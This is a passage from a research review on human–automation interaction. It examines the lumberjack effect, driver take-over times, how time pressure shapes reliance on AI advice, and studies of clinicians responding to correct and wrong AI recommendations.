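The first three averages differed significantly from zero, and the workload average narrowly missed significance. The results support the lumberjack effect, but tau measures how consistently performance changed, not by how much. Practitioners writing a safety case therefore can't use a tau of −0.34 to estimate the number of missed conflicts.

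The trade-off looked much stronger in six experiments in which the automation went from analysing information to recommending or choosing an action. The average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a breakdown, although the study-by-study figures show that only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown. A trade-off this strong would be an important warning about AI that recommends a heading or a treatment, but the −0.90 needs more support before anyone designs around it.

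The definition of failure also limits how far the meta-analysis applies to AI. The breakdown figure of −0.34 comes from experiments in which the automation stopped and people had to do its job by hand. When the automation gave wrong advice and people followed it, the researchers counted this as a sign of poor situation awareness and combined it with direct tests of what people knew. The figure therefore doesn't cover the main concern with an AI adviser, which is that it keeps working and misleads the operator.

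### Do professionals show the same pattern?

The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments. Jamieson and Skraaning examined the other four in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. Two used military personnel, in one case on tasks outside their expertise. One used airline pilots, whose routine performance improved with more automation. The fourth used en-route air traffic controllers and was the only one of the four to test performance after a breakdown. It found no effect on any measure. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the lumberjack effect may hold for simple tasks that students can learn in a few hours, but they see little evidence for it in complex work.

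They also doubt that degrees of automation usefully describe real systems. Several airlines wrote policies that ranked cockpit automation in fixed levels, then dropped those policies because pilots combine the autopilot, autothrottle and other functions in ways that don't fit a single scale. A language model would be at least as hard to rank, because a dispatcher could ask it to summarise a call and, seconds later, to recommend which ambulance to send.

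Jamieson and Skraaning (2019), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the prediction that a higher degree of automation reduces situation awareness and harms performance during failures. They studied licensed nuclear crews in a full-scope simulator. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, and the predicted harm to performance did not appear.

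Wickens and colleagues replied that the failure was in a plant valve, while the automation, a computerised system that guided crews through test procedures, worked throughout. A working assistant could well help a crew deal with a broken valve, but that doesn't show what would happen if the assistant itself were wrong. They also objected that there were only eight crews in each condition and that situation awareness was tested by asking which readings were important, not what the readings were. The crews' own ratings did suggest that they felt more out of the loop with more automation.

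The objection about the valve is convincing, and it is the most important one for AI. But a flaw in the nuclear study doesn't show that professionals do suffer from the lumberjack effect, and Wickens and colleagues say the question remains open. The possible benefits for professionals also matter. Balfe et al.'s *Impact of Automation*, a study of a complex control task, found that workload fell as automation increased, in both normal and disrupted periods. Performance also varied least between participants at the highest level of automation.

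### Handing work back and forth

If too much automation leaves operators out of practice, one remedy is to give them back some of the work. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift. A newer version is adaptive automation, which moves tasks between person and machine as conditions change. For example, software might take over fuel management when a pilot becomes overloaded and return it afterwards. "Adaptive" here means that the division of tasks changes, not that the software learns.

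In *Teaming With Technology*, Johnson (2025) pooled 35 studies published since 2000 that compared adaptive automation with fixed automation or manual work. She reports the results as Hedges' g, the difference between two conditions in standard deviations. Task performance improved by about 0.35, safety-related measures by about 0.30, and workload by about 0.50. These are small to medium effects by the usual rule of thumb.

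Johnson's figures warrant caution. She says she calculated how much the results varied between studies, but she doesn't report the numbers or list the 35 studies. Her comparison group also mixes fixed automation with no automation, so part of the gain may come from having any automation at all.

The review has almost no evidence on Bainbridge's main concern, because none of its 35 studies measured whether people kept their skills over the long term. Only two had people do the task by hand afterwards. One found no difference between adaptive and fixed automation, and the other found a slight decline after adaptive automation.

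### Driving as the bridging case

Driving is the closest link between older automation and AI. The software that recognises lanes, vehicles and pedestrians in an automated car has usually learned to do so from examples. When it reaches its limits, the driver may have only seconds to take over. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation by level. At level 2, the car steers and brakes, but the driver must keep watching the road. At level 3, the driver may do something else until the car issues a take-over request.

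Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) collected 129 studies of automation at level 2 or above, with 520 average take-over times, in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. Take-over time is the time from the request, or from the event that requires action, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. They compared conditions within studies, then results across studies, and finally combined both in one statistical model.

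All three methods gave the same picture. Drivers took over sooner when:

- the situation was more urgent;
- they were not holding a device or doing another visual task;
- they had already been through a take-over in the same experiment;
- they could hear or feel the request, instead of only seeing it.

Age had no consistent effect.

The effect of urgency makes average times easy to misread. In one study that Zhang and colleagues cite, drivers braked 0.87 seconds after a red stop sign appeared. In another they had a 60-second countdown and took 19.8 seconds on average. The second group wasn't necessarily less able to respond, since it had far more time to use. An earlier review of 25 studies shows the same pattern for the four most common time budgets:

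| Time budget | Mean take-over time | Time left for the average driver |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 1.14 s | 1.86 s |
| 4 s | 2.05 s | 1.95 s |
| 6 s | 2.69 s | 3.31 s |
| 7 s | 3.04 s | 3.96 s |

The average driver's response time of 1.14 seconds does not show that 3 seconds is enough time to take over. Zhang and colleagues cite a review which found that drivers with more time took over later but better, and which concluded that less than 7 seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver. Another review concluded that 10 seconds is adequate.

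The mean take-over time also doesn't show how long the slowest drivers need. Zhang and colleagues found that factors that raised the mean also tended to increase the spread between drivers. Suppose that a harder situation doubles the mean from 3 to 6 seconds and the standard deviation from 1 to 2. A driver who is two standard deviations slower than average then needs 10 seconds instead of 5, so a fixed 2-second margin added to the mean would be enough for this driver in the easier situation but 2 seconds too short in the harder one. Martens and Zhang (2020) similarly note in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, a later presentation of the meta-analysis, that collisions are outliers in the distribution. They add that the meta-analysis measured how fast people took over, not how well.

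Other driving research concerns what people do before the request. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review, found that situation awareness deteriorated when drivers did other things while using the automation. Drivers of highly automated cars have more opportunity to do so than drivers with adaptive cruise control, who still have to attend to the road. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe the earlier findings on workload as mixed for level 2 automation, where drivers are supposed to keep watching the road.

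Even the driving studies don't fully test whether older findings apply to AI. Almost all of the 129 studies used simulators, and every one gave the driver a signal, either a take-over request or a critical event on the road. Learned perception can fail without any signal. If a car doesn't recognise an obstacle, it won't issue a take-over request for it, and a driver who is looking elsewhere gets no prompt to look up. The measured times are therefore closer to a minimum for catching this kind of error, because they leave out the time a driver takes to suspect one.

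Drivers also know roughly what to do once they look up (brake or steer), whereas a control-room operator may first have to find out what has gone wrong. Johnsen and Park (2025), in *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight*, estimate that it can take 10 minutes to observe, understand and act correctly in a crisis. Their estimate comes from accident reviews and workshops, not experiments, but it is 60 times the 10 seconds suggested for drivers. Take-over times from driving are therefore unsuitable as time budgets for jobs that begin with diagnosis.

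### The case for applying the old findings

The best argument for applying older findings to AI is that people haven't changed. Operators' attention still drifts from a quiet display, and their skills still fade without use. Johnsen and Park rely on this argument when they apply Bainbridge's ironies of automation to the human oversight that European Union law requires for high-risk AI. They ask designers to start from what people can realistically do.

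Some of the older work is about advice from computers, which makes the comparison with AI even closer. Bainbridge wrote that operators who follow a computer's advice respond more slowly than those who work out the actions themselves, and that following advice gives them no practice in thinking the problem through. She cited a 1980 study in which computer help made overall performance worse, because operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload. An AI adviser can create the same extra work if its users don't trust it enough to stop doing the job themselves.

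Her point about real-time checking arguably applies more strongly now. The computers she described followed rules that an engineer could explain, even if no operator could keep up with them. With a learned system, even an operator with unlimited time might be unable to trace how it reached its answer.

### Where AI differs, and what experiments have tested

The argument against applying findings on older automation to AI is that learned systems fail differently. Johnsen and Park list several weaknesses of these systems, including brittleness (poor performance outside the situations covered by programming or training data) and having no model of cause and effect. They don't report experiments on how operators cope with these weaknesses. Four differences matter most to an operator, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

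The CAJA experiments described earlier are the most direct test of updates. They found that updating to a more accurate AI could lower joint performance. Conventional software also changes, but its engineers can usually list what they altered. Retraining a model can shift its errors to cases that operators haven't been warned about.

Operators can't easily predict when a learned system will fail. This unpredictability may not always be harmful, because people in the complacency experiments caught more errors when the software's reliability varied. But those participants saw its reliability change every ten minutes. An AI system that is right for weeks and then fails on an unusual patient will seem constant to the person using it, and people in the experiments missed the most errors when reliability was constant.

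Plausible errors are harder to study with the older experimental designs. In the complacency experiments, a fault was a pointer away from the middle of its gauge, and anyone who looked could see it. A wrong diagnosis from an AI may look exactly like a right one, so the operator has to look at it and also know enough to disagree. Catch rates for this kind of error are therefore probably lower than in the gauge experiments, though we can't tell from those experiments how much lower.

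The closest older evidence on fluent explanations concerns transparency, meaning displays that show what the automation is doing and why. Johnson reports that people generally used adaptive automation better with such displays. But a display that correctly shows "assisting because workload is high" is very different from a language model's persuasive reasons for a wrong answer, so this finding doesn't show that such reasons are harmless.

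These differences weaken some of Bainbridge's remedies more than her diagnosis. She wanted automation to fail obviously, but a fluent wrong answer is hard to notice. Where operators have to monitor the details of a computer's decisions, she wanted the computer to use methods they could follow, which most learned systems don't. For failures of intermediate speed, she suggested drilled manual responses, which depend on understanding the system well enough to cover every category of failure. An instructor can list those categories for a pressure valve, but a list for a learned system will be incomplete and may be out of date after the next update.

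## How does time pressure change the way people use AI advice?

If nobody can list a learned system's failures in advance, operators have to catch them as they happen, in whatever time they have. In a handful of laboratory experiments, researchers gave people a task and an AI adviser that was sometimes wrong, then compared what people did when they had a few seconds with what they did when they had longer.

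People under time pressure mostly do what the AI suggests when the advice is already on the screen as they start. When they commit to their own answer before seeing the advice, the results are mixed and seem to depend on which part of the task the time limit shortens.

### When the advice comes first

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, asked 47 online workers to predict whether a student would pass or fail a class. Participants saw ten facts about each student, such as weekly study hours and past failures, together with the AI's prediction, and had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds to answer. The researchers said the AI was 85% accurate, but its predictions in the test were right only 58.3% of the time. In 8 of the 36 cases, they had reversed a correct prediction of medium difficulty to create errors that a trained participant should be able to spot.

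Participants rejected the reversed predictions 48% of the time with 10 seconds and 67% of the time with 25 seconds. There were only two possible answers, so rejecting a wrong prediction meant giving the right one. The fitted trend was a gain of about one percentage point per second, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 1.8 points, so it is fairly certain that extra time helped, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. On the other 28 cases, participants disagreed with the AI only about 10% of the time at every limit, so extra time did not simply make them more likely to disagree.

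The percentages imply that the AI made 7 errors in those 28 cases that the researchers had not planted. Participants disagreed with the AI in 10% of the cases, or about 3, so they caught fewer than half of these errors even if every disagreement was about one of them. The planted errors were evidently easier to spot, so 48% and 67% probably overstate how often people catch the AI's real mistakes.

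Rastogi and colleagues explain the effect of time by anchoring. People start from the first answer they meet, adjust away from it, and stop adjusting too soon when time is short. The researchers model a judgement as a product of three sources of information, each raised to a power that represents its weight:

$$\frac{P(\text{fail})}{P(\text{pass})} = (\text{odds from the facts})^{\alpha} \times (\text{odds from the advice})^{\beta} \times (\text{odds beforehand})^{\gamma}$$

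A rational person multiplies their starting odds by the odds from the facts and the odds from the AI's advice. An anchored person does the same but first raises the advice's odds to a power $\beta$ greater than 1. Suppose "pass" and "fail" were equally likely beforehand, the facts favour "fail" by 3 to 1, and the AI predicts "pass", which its track record makes 2 to 1 evidence for "pass". The rational person's odds of "fail" are 3 × 1/2 = 1.5, so they overrule the AI. With $\beta = 2$, the odds are 3 × (1/2)² = 0.75, so the anchored person follows it.

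People can also follow the AI without being biased. If 10 seconds is too short to take in all the facts, the facts they have read might favour "fail" by only 1.5 to 1. The odds of "fail" are then 0.75 even with $\beta = 1$, and following the AI is the sensible choice. The first experiment had no unaided participants working at 10 seconds, so it can't show whether people anchored on the AI's advice or lacked time to read. Training that warns about anchoring won't help someone who hasn't had time to read.

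A second experiment, with 479 people, does isolate the effect of the advice. In cases where the AI was wrong and had given its prediction a low probability of being right, people who worked alone for 25 seconds got 61.8% right, compared with 37.5% for people who had the same 25 seconds but also saw the prediction.

Experienced professionals also shift their judgements towards AI advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts, more than half of them with over 15 years of experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. The experts judged 20 images alone and, two weeks later, the same 20 with a working AI's prediction on screen. Half of the images in each round had a 10-second countdown. About half of the AI's predictions were highly accurate, and the rest contained substantial errors.

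To measure reliance, the researchers compared each expert's unaided estimate $I$, the AI's prediction $A$ and the expert's final estimate $F$:

$$\text{reliance} = \frac{|F-I|}{|F-I|+|F-A|}$$

A person's reliance score is 0 if they ignore the advice and 1 if they adopt it completely. An expert who first said 20%, saw a prediction of 40% and then said 30% scores 0.5. The mean was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference. In the example, that would move the final estimate from 29.6% to 30.8%, a small change for any one image. Each step up through four bands of professional experience lowered reliance by about 0.06, similar to the amount the countdown raised it.

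The measure ignores the direction of a change, so an expert who moved away from the advice, from 20% to 10%, would still score 0.25. It also counts ordinary inconsistency as reliance. No group repeated the task without the AI, and hurried estimates may well be less consistent than careful ones, so some of the rise from 0.48 to 0.54 could be unrelated to the advice.

The countdown did not make harmful reliance more frequent. Wrong advice moved an expert from the right side of a clinical threshold (25% tumour cells) to the wrong side in 19 of 280 assessments in each condition, with and without the countdown, or about 7%. The mistakes made with the countdown were larger, on average 27.8 percentage points from the truth against 19.4, but 19 cases in each condition are too few for a firm conclusion. The 7% is a share of all assessments, not just those with wrong advice, so it doesn't show how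 often experts caught wrong advice.

Overall, the AI still helped when time was short. Under the countdown, the experts' average error was 15.3 points working alone and 12.2 with the AI. Their error with the AI was even lower than the 13.6 they averaged working alone without a countdown, although practice may have contributed, because the round with the AI always came second.

### When people decide for themselves first

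The order of advice and judgement matters even without time pressure. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), lay people judged defendants' guilt from witness testimony, with an AI assessment that was sometimes wrong. Wrong assessments reduced accuracy more when people saw them before giving their own judgement than when they saw them afterwards.

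In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) studied non-experts who made an initial decision on tasks such as estimating a count, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final decision. Participants generally stuck to their first answers, and they were less likely to follow the AI when they had less time for the final decision.

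This seems to contradict Rastogi and colleagues, whose participants followed the AI more when they were short of time. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) suggests that both results come from anchoring: people under pressure have less time to move away from whichever answer came first, the AI's or their own. If so, the same deadline produces over-reliance when people see the AI's answer first and under-reliance when they decide first. For example, a controller short of time would be less likely to reject a wrong proposal they had read first, or to give up a turn they had already chosen for a better one from the AI.

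*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) most directly compares showing AI advice before and after people give an initial answer. Lay participants prescribed medicines to sick aliens by applying logical rules to their symptoms. Some saw the AI's recommendation and explanation before answering, some saw them after an initial answer, some had no AI, and some had a random mix. In the larger experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, with or without on-screen timers.

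With the timers, people over-relied more and answered faster when the advice came first than in the other conditions. Without the timers, these differences did not appear. Mastrianni and colleagues note that accuracy under pressure was similar across the kinds of support, so giving advice at the start saved time with no obvious loss of average accuracy. But people may still have caught fewer of the AI's errors, as the greater over-reliance suggests.

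Swaroop and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment in which 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a timer. The timer changed people's behaviour when they first worked under it, and they went on behaving in much the same way after it was removed. If the same happens at work, people could carry habits from a busy hour into a quiet one, when they have time to check the AI's advice. Because of this carry-over, experiments that switch the same people between short and long time limits, as Rastogi and colleagues did, may understate the effect of time pressure.

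### Two results that do not fit

Anchoring on the first answer can't fully explain the effect of time pressure, because a face-matching study found a different pattern. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 online participants pairs of photographs for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and asked whether both were of the same person. Participants gave their own answer, saw the answer of a simulated facial recognition system, and then gave a final answer. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time.

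Participants committed to an answer first. They changed it in 17.7% of cases after a 2-second look and in 14.8% after a 10-second look, nearly always to agree with the system. This is the opposite of what anchoring predicts, which is that the shortest limit would make them hold on to their own answers.

The likely reason is that Hua and colleagues limited a different part of the task. Participants had limited time to view the photographs but could take as long as they liked to answer. The short limit therefore weakened their own evidence and left them free to reconsider. The reported averages imply that their first answers were about 63% accurate after 2 seconds and 68% after 10, so they disagreed with an accurate system more often after 2 seconds. Hua and colleagues give the same explanation. By a rough calculation, it accounts for much, but perhaps not all, of the extra switching.

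The system's advice raised overall accuracy at every time limit, most of all at 2 seconds. When the advice was wrong, however, accuracy fell by 44% of its starting value after a 2-second look and by 31% after a 10-second look. The difference between these drops was not statistically significant, but the system gave only two wrong answers at each time limit, so the experiment had little chance of detecting a difference. Final accuracy was between 77.6% and 79.8%, well below the 92.3% that participants would have reached by always agreeing with the system.

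A luggage-screening study counts against the idea that time pressure makes people rely more on advice they receive before starting a task, because it found no such increase. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, had 45 novices look for guns and knives in X-ray images by moving a small window over each bag. One group had 5 seconds per bag and the other had 10. Before participants searched half of the bags, an aid that was 85% accurate indicated whether there was a threat.

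Participants were right 90.4% of the time when they had 10 seconds to answer and 83.7% when they had 5. Most of the extra errors were missed weapons, and some of those may have come from running out of time, because a late answer counted as "no threat". The aid slightly reduced accuracy, from 88.3% to 86.3%. Time pressure did not change the aid's effect on accuracy, speed or how much of the image people searched.

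Rieger and colleagues point out that people were already better at the task than the aid, so had little reason to rely on it more. They also note that earlier experiments with stricter time limits and highly reliable aids found greater reliance. Perhaps people in a hurry use an aid only if they think it is better than their own rushed judgement.

| Experiment | Participants | What came first | What the clock limited | What people did with less time |
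|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rastogi and colleagues | 47 lay people | Advice | The whole decision (10–25 s) | Caught fewer planted errors |
| Swaroop and colleagues | 316 lay people | Advice, in one of the conditions | Each puzzle and the session | Over-relied more on advice that came first |
| Rosbach and colleagues | 28 pathology experts | Advice, in the second round | The whole estimate (10 s or no limit) | Moved slightly further towards the advice |
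| Rieger and colleagues | 45 lay people | Advice | Search and answer (5 or 10 s) | Made more errors but relied on the aid no more |
| Cao and colleagues | Lay people | Own decision | The final decision | Followed the advice less |
| Hua and colleagues | 129 lay people | Own decision | Viewing only (2, 5 or 10 s) | Switched to the system's answer more often |

Two effects of time pressure best explain these results. People with less time to look have weaker evidence of their own, which makes advice more attractive, and people with less time to reconsider tend to keep the answer they already have. When advice comes first, both effects favour accepting it. When it comes after people have formed an answer, the effects oppose each other, and the outcome depends on whether the deadline mainly cuts the time for looking or for reconsidering. This explanation fits all the rows except luggage screening,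 but it was developed after the results were known. An experiment that varied the order and the two kinds of time separately would test it properly.

### What the remedies cost

Asking people for a provisional decision before showing them the advice is the remedy with the clearest rationale. This step takes at least as long as an unaided decision, which is a few seconds in simple tasks. Hua and colleagues cite studies in which people without a time limit took 5 to 6 seconds to judge a pair of faces. But the controller with 90 seconds in the earlier example has no time for a provisional decision.

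Making a judgement before seeing the AI's advice may add little time for someone who would have made an independent judgement anyway. Swaroop and colleagues cite a study of clinical imaging that found no difference in time between showing the advice before the judgement and showing it after. In their own timed experiment, though, people were faster when they saw the advice first, probably because some of them skipped the reasoning that could have caught an error.

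According to research that Mastrianni and colleagues review, asking people for a provisional decision can also make them less willing to accept the AI's recommendations, right or wrong, and users find systems that do this less useful. In the alien task, accuracy under time pressure was similar, so there is no sign of an overall gain to offset the lost speed.

Showing advice only after a first answer may still suit some people. Swaroop and colleagues could predict from people's behavior in the first half of a session who would over-rely on the AI in the second half, and they suggest slowing those people down this way. Among participants who had a mix of support, only those who did not over-rely were more accurate than both people without AI and the AI alone. A simulator session with planted errors might identify operators who over-rely, though the study did not show that the tendency persists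 from one day to the next.

A designer can also hold the advice back for a few seconds without requiring an answer. The user loses exactly that much time, but none of these experiments measured the benefit under a deadline. The results of Cao and colleagues suggest a risk, because people with little time left for a final decision are less likely to use the advice at all. A correct warning held back for ten seconds could therefore go unused.

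In their second experiment, Rastogi and colleagues tried to give people more time where it was most useful. People had 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 seconds when it was high, so the average stayed at 17.5 seconds. Changing the limits alone did little. Another group had the same limits and was also shown whether the AI's confidence was low or high. When the AI was wrong and its confidence was low, this group got 43.8% of cases right, compared with 36% to 38% in the other groups that saw the AI's predictions.

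That gain did persist under a deadline, and a one-word label takes hardly any time to read. But the group's overall accuracy was 61.9%, the same as that of people working alone, who were still far more accurate on those low-confidence errors, at 61.8%. The study also didn't test the label with a uniform time limit, so it isn't clear whether it would help someone who had only 10 seconds.

The method also has a practical limit, because it moves time from easy cases to doubtful ones. An invoice checker can do this, but a controller with one conflict on the screen has no other case to take time from. When the system is confident but wrong, users would also have the least time to catch the errors they least expect.

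Longer explanations look less promising under a deadline. The AI in the alien task always gave its reason, and people still over-relied more when they were in a hurry. Rosbach and colleagues displayed example images and marked the cells that the AI had detected, but had no comparison group without these displays, so their experiment can't show whether the displays reduced or increased reliance. They suspect an increase, because explanations can build trust. Mastrianni and colleagues report that, in research without deadlines, explanations reduced over-reliance in some studies and increased it in others. One possible reason is that people engage with an explanation only if the benefit seems worth the effort, which is less likely when the deadline is short.

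Another approach is to summarize the relevant information without making a recommendation, so that people have to reach their own conclusion. In an online trauma experiment by Mastrianni and colleagues, this kind of summary did not slow medical providers down, but it did not significantly improve their decisions either.

### How far the results carry

Apart from the pathology experts, nearly all the participants in these timed experiments were lay people who had learned the task less than an hour earlier. Experience lowered reliance on AI advice among the pathologists, so trained operators may resist bad advice better than online workers do, but they may also reject more good advice.

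In most of these experiments, the AI made errors far more often than a good system would. This affects both how alert people are and what an experimenter can detect. Suppose the share of AI errors that people catch falls from 67% to 48%. If the AI is wrong in 42% of cases, as it was for Rastogi and colleagues, this lowers overall accuracy by 8 percentage points. If the AI is wrong once in a thousand cases, it lowers overall accuracy by only about 0.02 points. Experimenters who measured only overall accuracy would miss the change, even though operators would be letting through about half of the errors instead of a third.

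A countdown in a browser also creates only mild time pressure, because participants lost at most a small bonus and the case did not get worse while they thought. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists usually feel pressure from the number of cases waiting, not from a timer on each one. Operators in time-critical jobs often face both kinds of pressure, along with radio calls and interruptions that none of these experiments included.

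Users of language models also need time to read the output, and there is even less evidence on how time pressure affects them. In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) had 40 freelance developers build web applications with AI tools of their choice, in either one hour or four. The researchers recorded each developer's steps and used software to estimate how many the same work would have taken without AI. If a developer took 11 steps instead of an estimated 20, the share saved was 9/20, or 0.45. The average share saved was 0.451 with the one-hour limit and 0.308 with the four-hour limit. Developers with the one-hour limit reused the AI's output more directly and went back and forth with it less.

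This agrees with the idea that people check less when time is short, but the experiment was designed to validate the new measure. Padmakumar and colleagues assumed that time pressure increases reliance and treated the higher score as a sign that the measure worked. Their developers could also check the code by running it. A dispatcher who has 20 seconds to read and act on a paragraph of fluent advice usually has no such test, so an hour-long programming task is a poor guide to how often the dispatcher would catch bad advice.

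## What have studies of emergency and hospital staff found?

Researchers have tested AI advice on working medical staff by giving surgeons and nurses past cases to judge, watching intensive-care physicians treat a mannequin, and running randomised trials on live emergency calls. Clinicians usually did somewhat better with good advice. Their response to bad advice varied widely. Physicians in one study stopped most of it, while nurses in another could no longer tell emergencies from stable patients. In the largest live dispatch trial, correct alerts made almost no difference.

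### Trauma decisions against a clock

When a badly injured child reaches an emergency department, the team leader listens to the ambulance crew and the examining doctor, and decides within minutes whether the child needs a blood transfusion, brain surgery or another life-saving intervention. Mastrianni and colleagues reproduced this task online with 35 surgeons, physicians and advanced practice providers (such as nurse practitioners) from six US hospital systems. All had trauma training, and 22 were still residents or fellows. The decision data come from 34 participants because one had trouble with the videos.

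Each participant worked through 12 cases based on real records. The researchers chose cases for which a statistical model gave a borderline risk of needing blood or brain surgery, so the decisions were hard. A recorded voice read out the reports for 73 to 108 seconds while a clock counted down, and participants had another 30 seconds after the voice finished. Three cases had no AI support. In three others, a display collected the findings as the voice read them out and highlighted the abnormal ones. In the remaining six, the same display added risk predictions and recommendations about blood and surgery once the voice finished. The researchers simulated the AI, which gave each participant 12 recommendations, 3 of them deliberately wrong. Participants knew that it could make mistakes, but not how often.

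| Comparison | Odds ratio for a correct decision | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary and recommendations vs no support | 1.80 | 1.21–2.70 | 0.01 |
| Summary alone vs no support | 1.26 | 0.79–1.98 | 0.33 |
| Summary and recommendations vs summary alone | 1.44 | 0.96–2.14 | 0.15 |

An odds ratio of 1.80 means that the odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with recommendations as without support, after adjusting for differences between cases and between specialties. Before that adjustment, providers were right about 56% of the time without support and about 65% of the time with recommendations. The summary alone did not significantly improve accuracy, but it wasn't significantly worse than the summary with recommendations, so the experiment doesn't establish that recommendations are better than summaries. Neither kind of support slowed providers down.

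It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the recommendations, because most participants had already decided when the recommendations appeared. About half of the first answers came before the voice had reached the examination findings, and participants changed only 11% of their first answers. In 134 of the 408 decisions with a recommendation, participants moved on to the next patient before it appeared on the screen.

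Final answers given while the voice was still reading were right 64% of the time in cases with recommendations and 55% of the time in cases with the summary alone, even though the display was the same in both until the voice stopped. Part of the difference arises because a provider who corrected an early mistake after seeing the recommendation no longer counted among the early answers. Only 16 decisions changed from wrong to right this way, too few to explain most of the difference. The rest could be chance, or providers may have listened more carefully when they expected a recommendation.

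The late arrival of the advice reflects a difficulty for designers. Software that reads scans can prepare its advice before the radiologist opens the image, but an AI in a trauma bay receives most of the information at the same time as the team, or later. Mastrianni and colleagues point out that early recommendations can influence more decisions but are based on less information. Later ones are likely to be more accurate, but by then people have made up their minds.

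### What clinicians do with wrong advice

In the trauma experiment, wrong recommendations rarely led participants to abandon a correct answer. In 71 decisions, the participant was still working on the case when a wrong recommendation appeared. Participants had already chosen the right answer in 31 of these, and they switched to the wrong one only twice. In another 26, they had already chosen the same wrong answer as the AI, and they kept it.

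Participants ended up with the right answer in 36 of the 71 decisions where the AI was wrong, a catch rate of 51%, but in 29 of those 36 they kept an answer they had chosen before the AI gave its own. Good advice was nearly as unlikely to change their answers. The AI gave a correct recommendation after 66 wrong answers, and participants corrected only 15 of them. Cao and colleagues found that lay people also kept their first answers when they had little time to reconsider.

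Clinicians might find it harder to reject a recommendation at work than in the online experiment, which involved no team, legal risk or real patient. Some of the trauma providers worried that going against the AI could bring legal consequences or cause distrust within the team, and a surgical resident expected to be more afraid of contradicting it in real time.

Nurses in another study were much more easily led. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University describe their experiment in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). They asked 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to review ten historical intensive-care cases and rate how concerned they were about each patient. Participants saw the patient's data under one of four conditions:

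- with no AI support;
- with a predicted percentage chance that the patient would need emergency care;
- with AI annotations that marked the relevant data;
- with both the prediction and the annotations.

Good performance meant high concern for the patients who had become emergencies and low concern for the others.

Participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) gives slightly different figures, a gain of 50% to 60% and a loss of over 100%.

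The percentages appear to refer to the gap between people's concern for emergencies and their concern for other patients, which would explain how a decline can exceed 100%. Suppose nurses without AI rate their concern at 7 for emergencies and 4 for stable patients, a gap of 3 points. A 60% improvement widens the gap to 4.8 points. A 100% decline closes it, and a 120% decline reverses it to −0.6, meaning the nurses worry slightly more about the stable patients than about the emergencies.

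Nurses did not reliably recognise when the algorithm was wrong, even on some cases that they handled easily on their own. The researchers think this happened because the prediction changed how people read the rest of the data, not because the nurses were lazy or consciously decided to leave the judgement to the AI.

These percentages describe the best and worst predictions, not typical ones, and an average can hide the worst. If nine predictions in ten were as good as the best and one were as misleading as the worst, performance would still improve by about 43% on average. A hospital that saw only that average would probably buy the system.

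*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) found far more resistance to bad advice. The researchers tested 38 intensive-care physicians in a simulated hospital room with a mannequin, a vital-signs monitor, a paper chart and a researcher who played the bedside nurse. Each physician treated six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, by choosing doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. The physicians chose their doses before seeing the AI's recommendations, which the researchers had written. Four of the six recommendations were safe, and two were extreme overdoses or underdoses. The physicians could then revise their doses, and they said whether they would stop a machine from carrying out the AI's recommendation.

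The physicians in the simulator stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations. The figure rises to 92% if it includes cases in which a physician asked for a more senior colleague's opinion, because the colleague would probably have rejected the advice. Asking requires an available colleague and enough time, and these physicians were under no time pressure. Junior physicians asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases and senior physicians in 28%, so a short deadline would probably make juniors' protection against unsafe advice fall more than seniors'.

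The physicians also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. If 10 in 1,000 recommendations were unsafe, physicians would stop about 8 of the 10 at these rates, and 287 of the 990 safe ones. Stopping a safe recommendation isn't necessarily a mistake, because nobody knows the best dose for a given patient and the physicians' own first choices varied widely. But a system whose users reject more than a quarter of its good advice will bring less benefit than its accuracy suggests.

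In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse also followed a script to try up to three times to change the physician's mind. The physician's decision stayed the same 95% of the time, but two junior physicians who had stopped the unsafe recommendation then agreed to let it go ahead.

| Study | Participants | Deadline | Own answer first? | The wrong advice | Response to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trauma cases | 34 trained providers | Up to about two minutes | Usually | Wrong answer on a borderline decision | Abandoned 2 of 31 correct answers |
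| Patient-monitoring cases | 450 nursing students, 12 nurses | None described | Not required | Misleading percentage | Up to 120% worse than without AI |
| Intensive-care simulator | 38 physicians | None | Always | Extreme dose | Stopped 83% |

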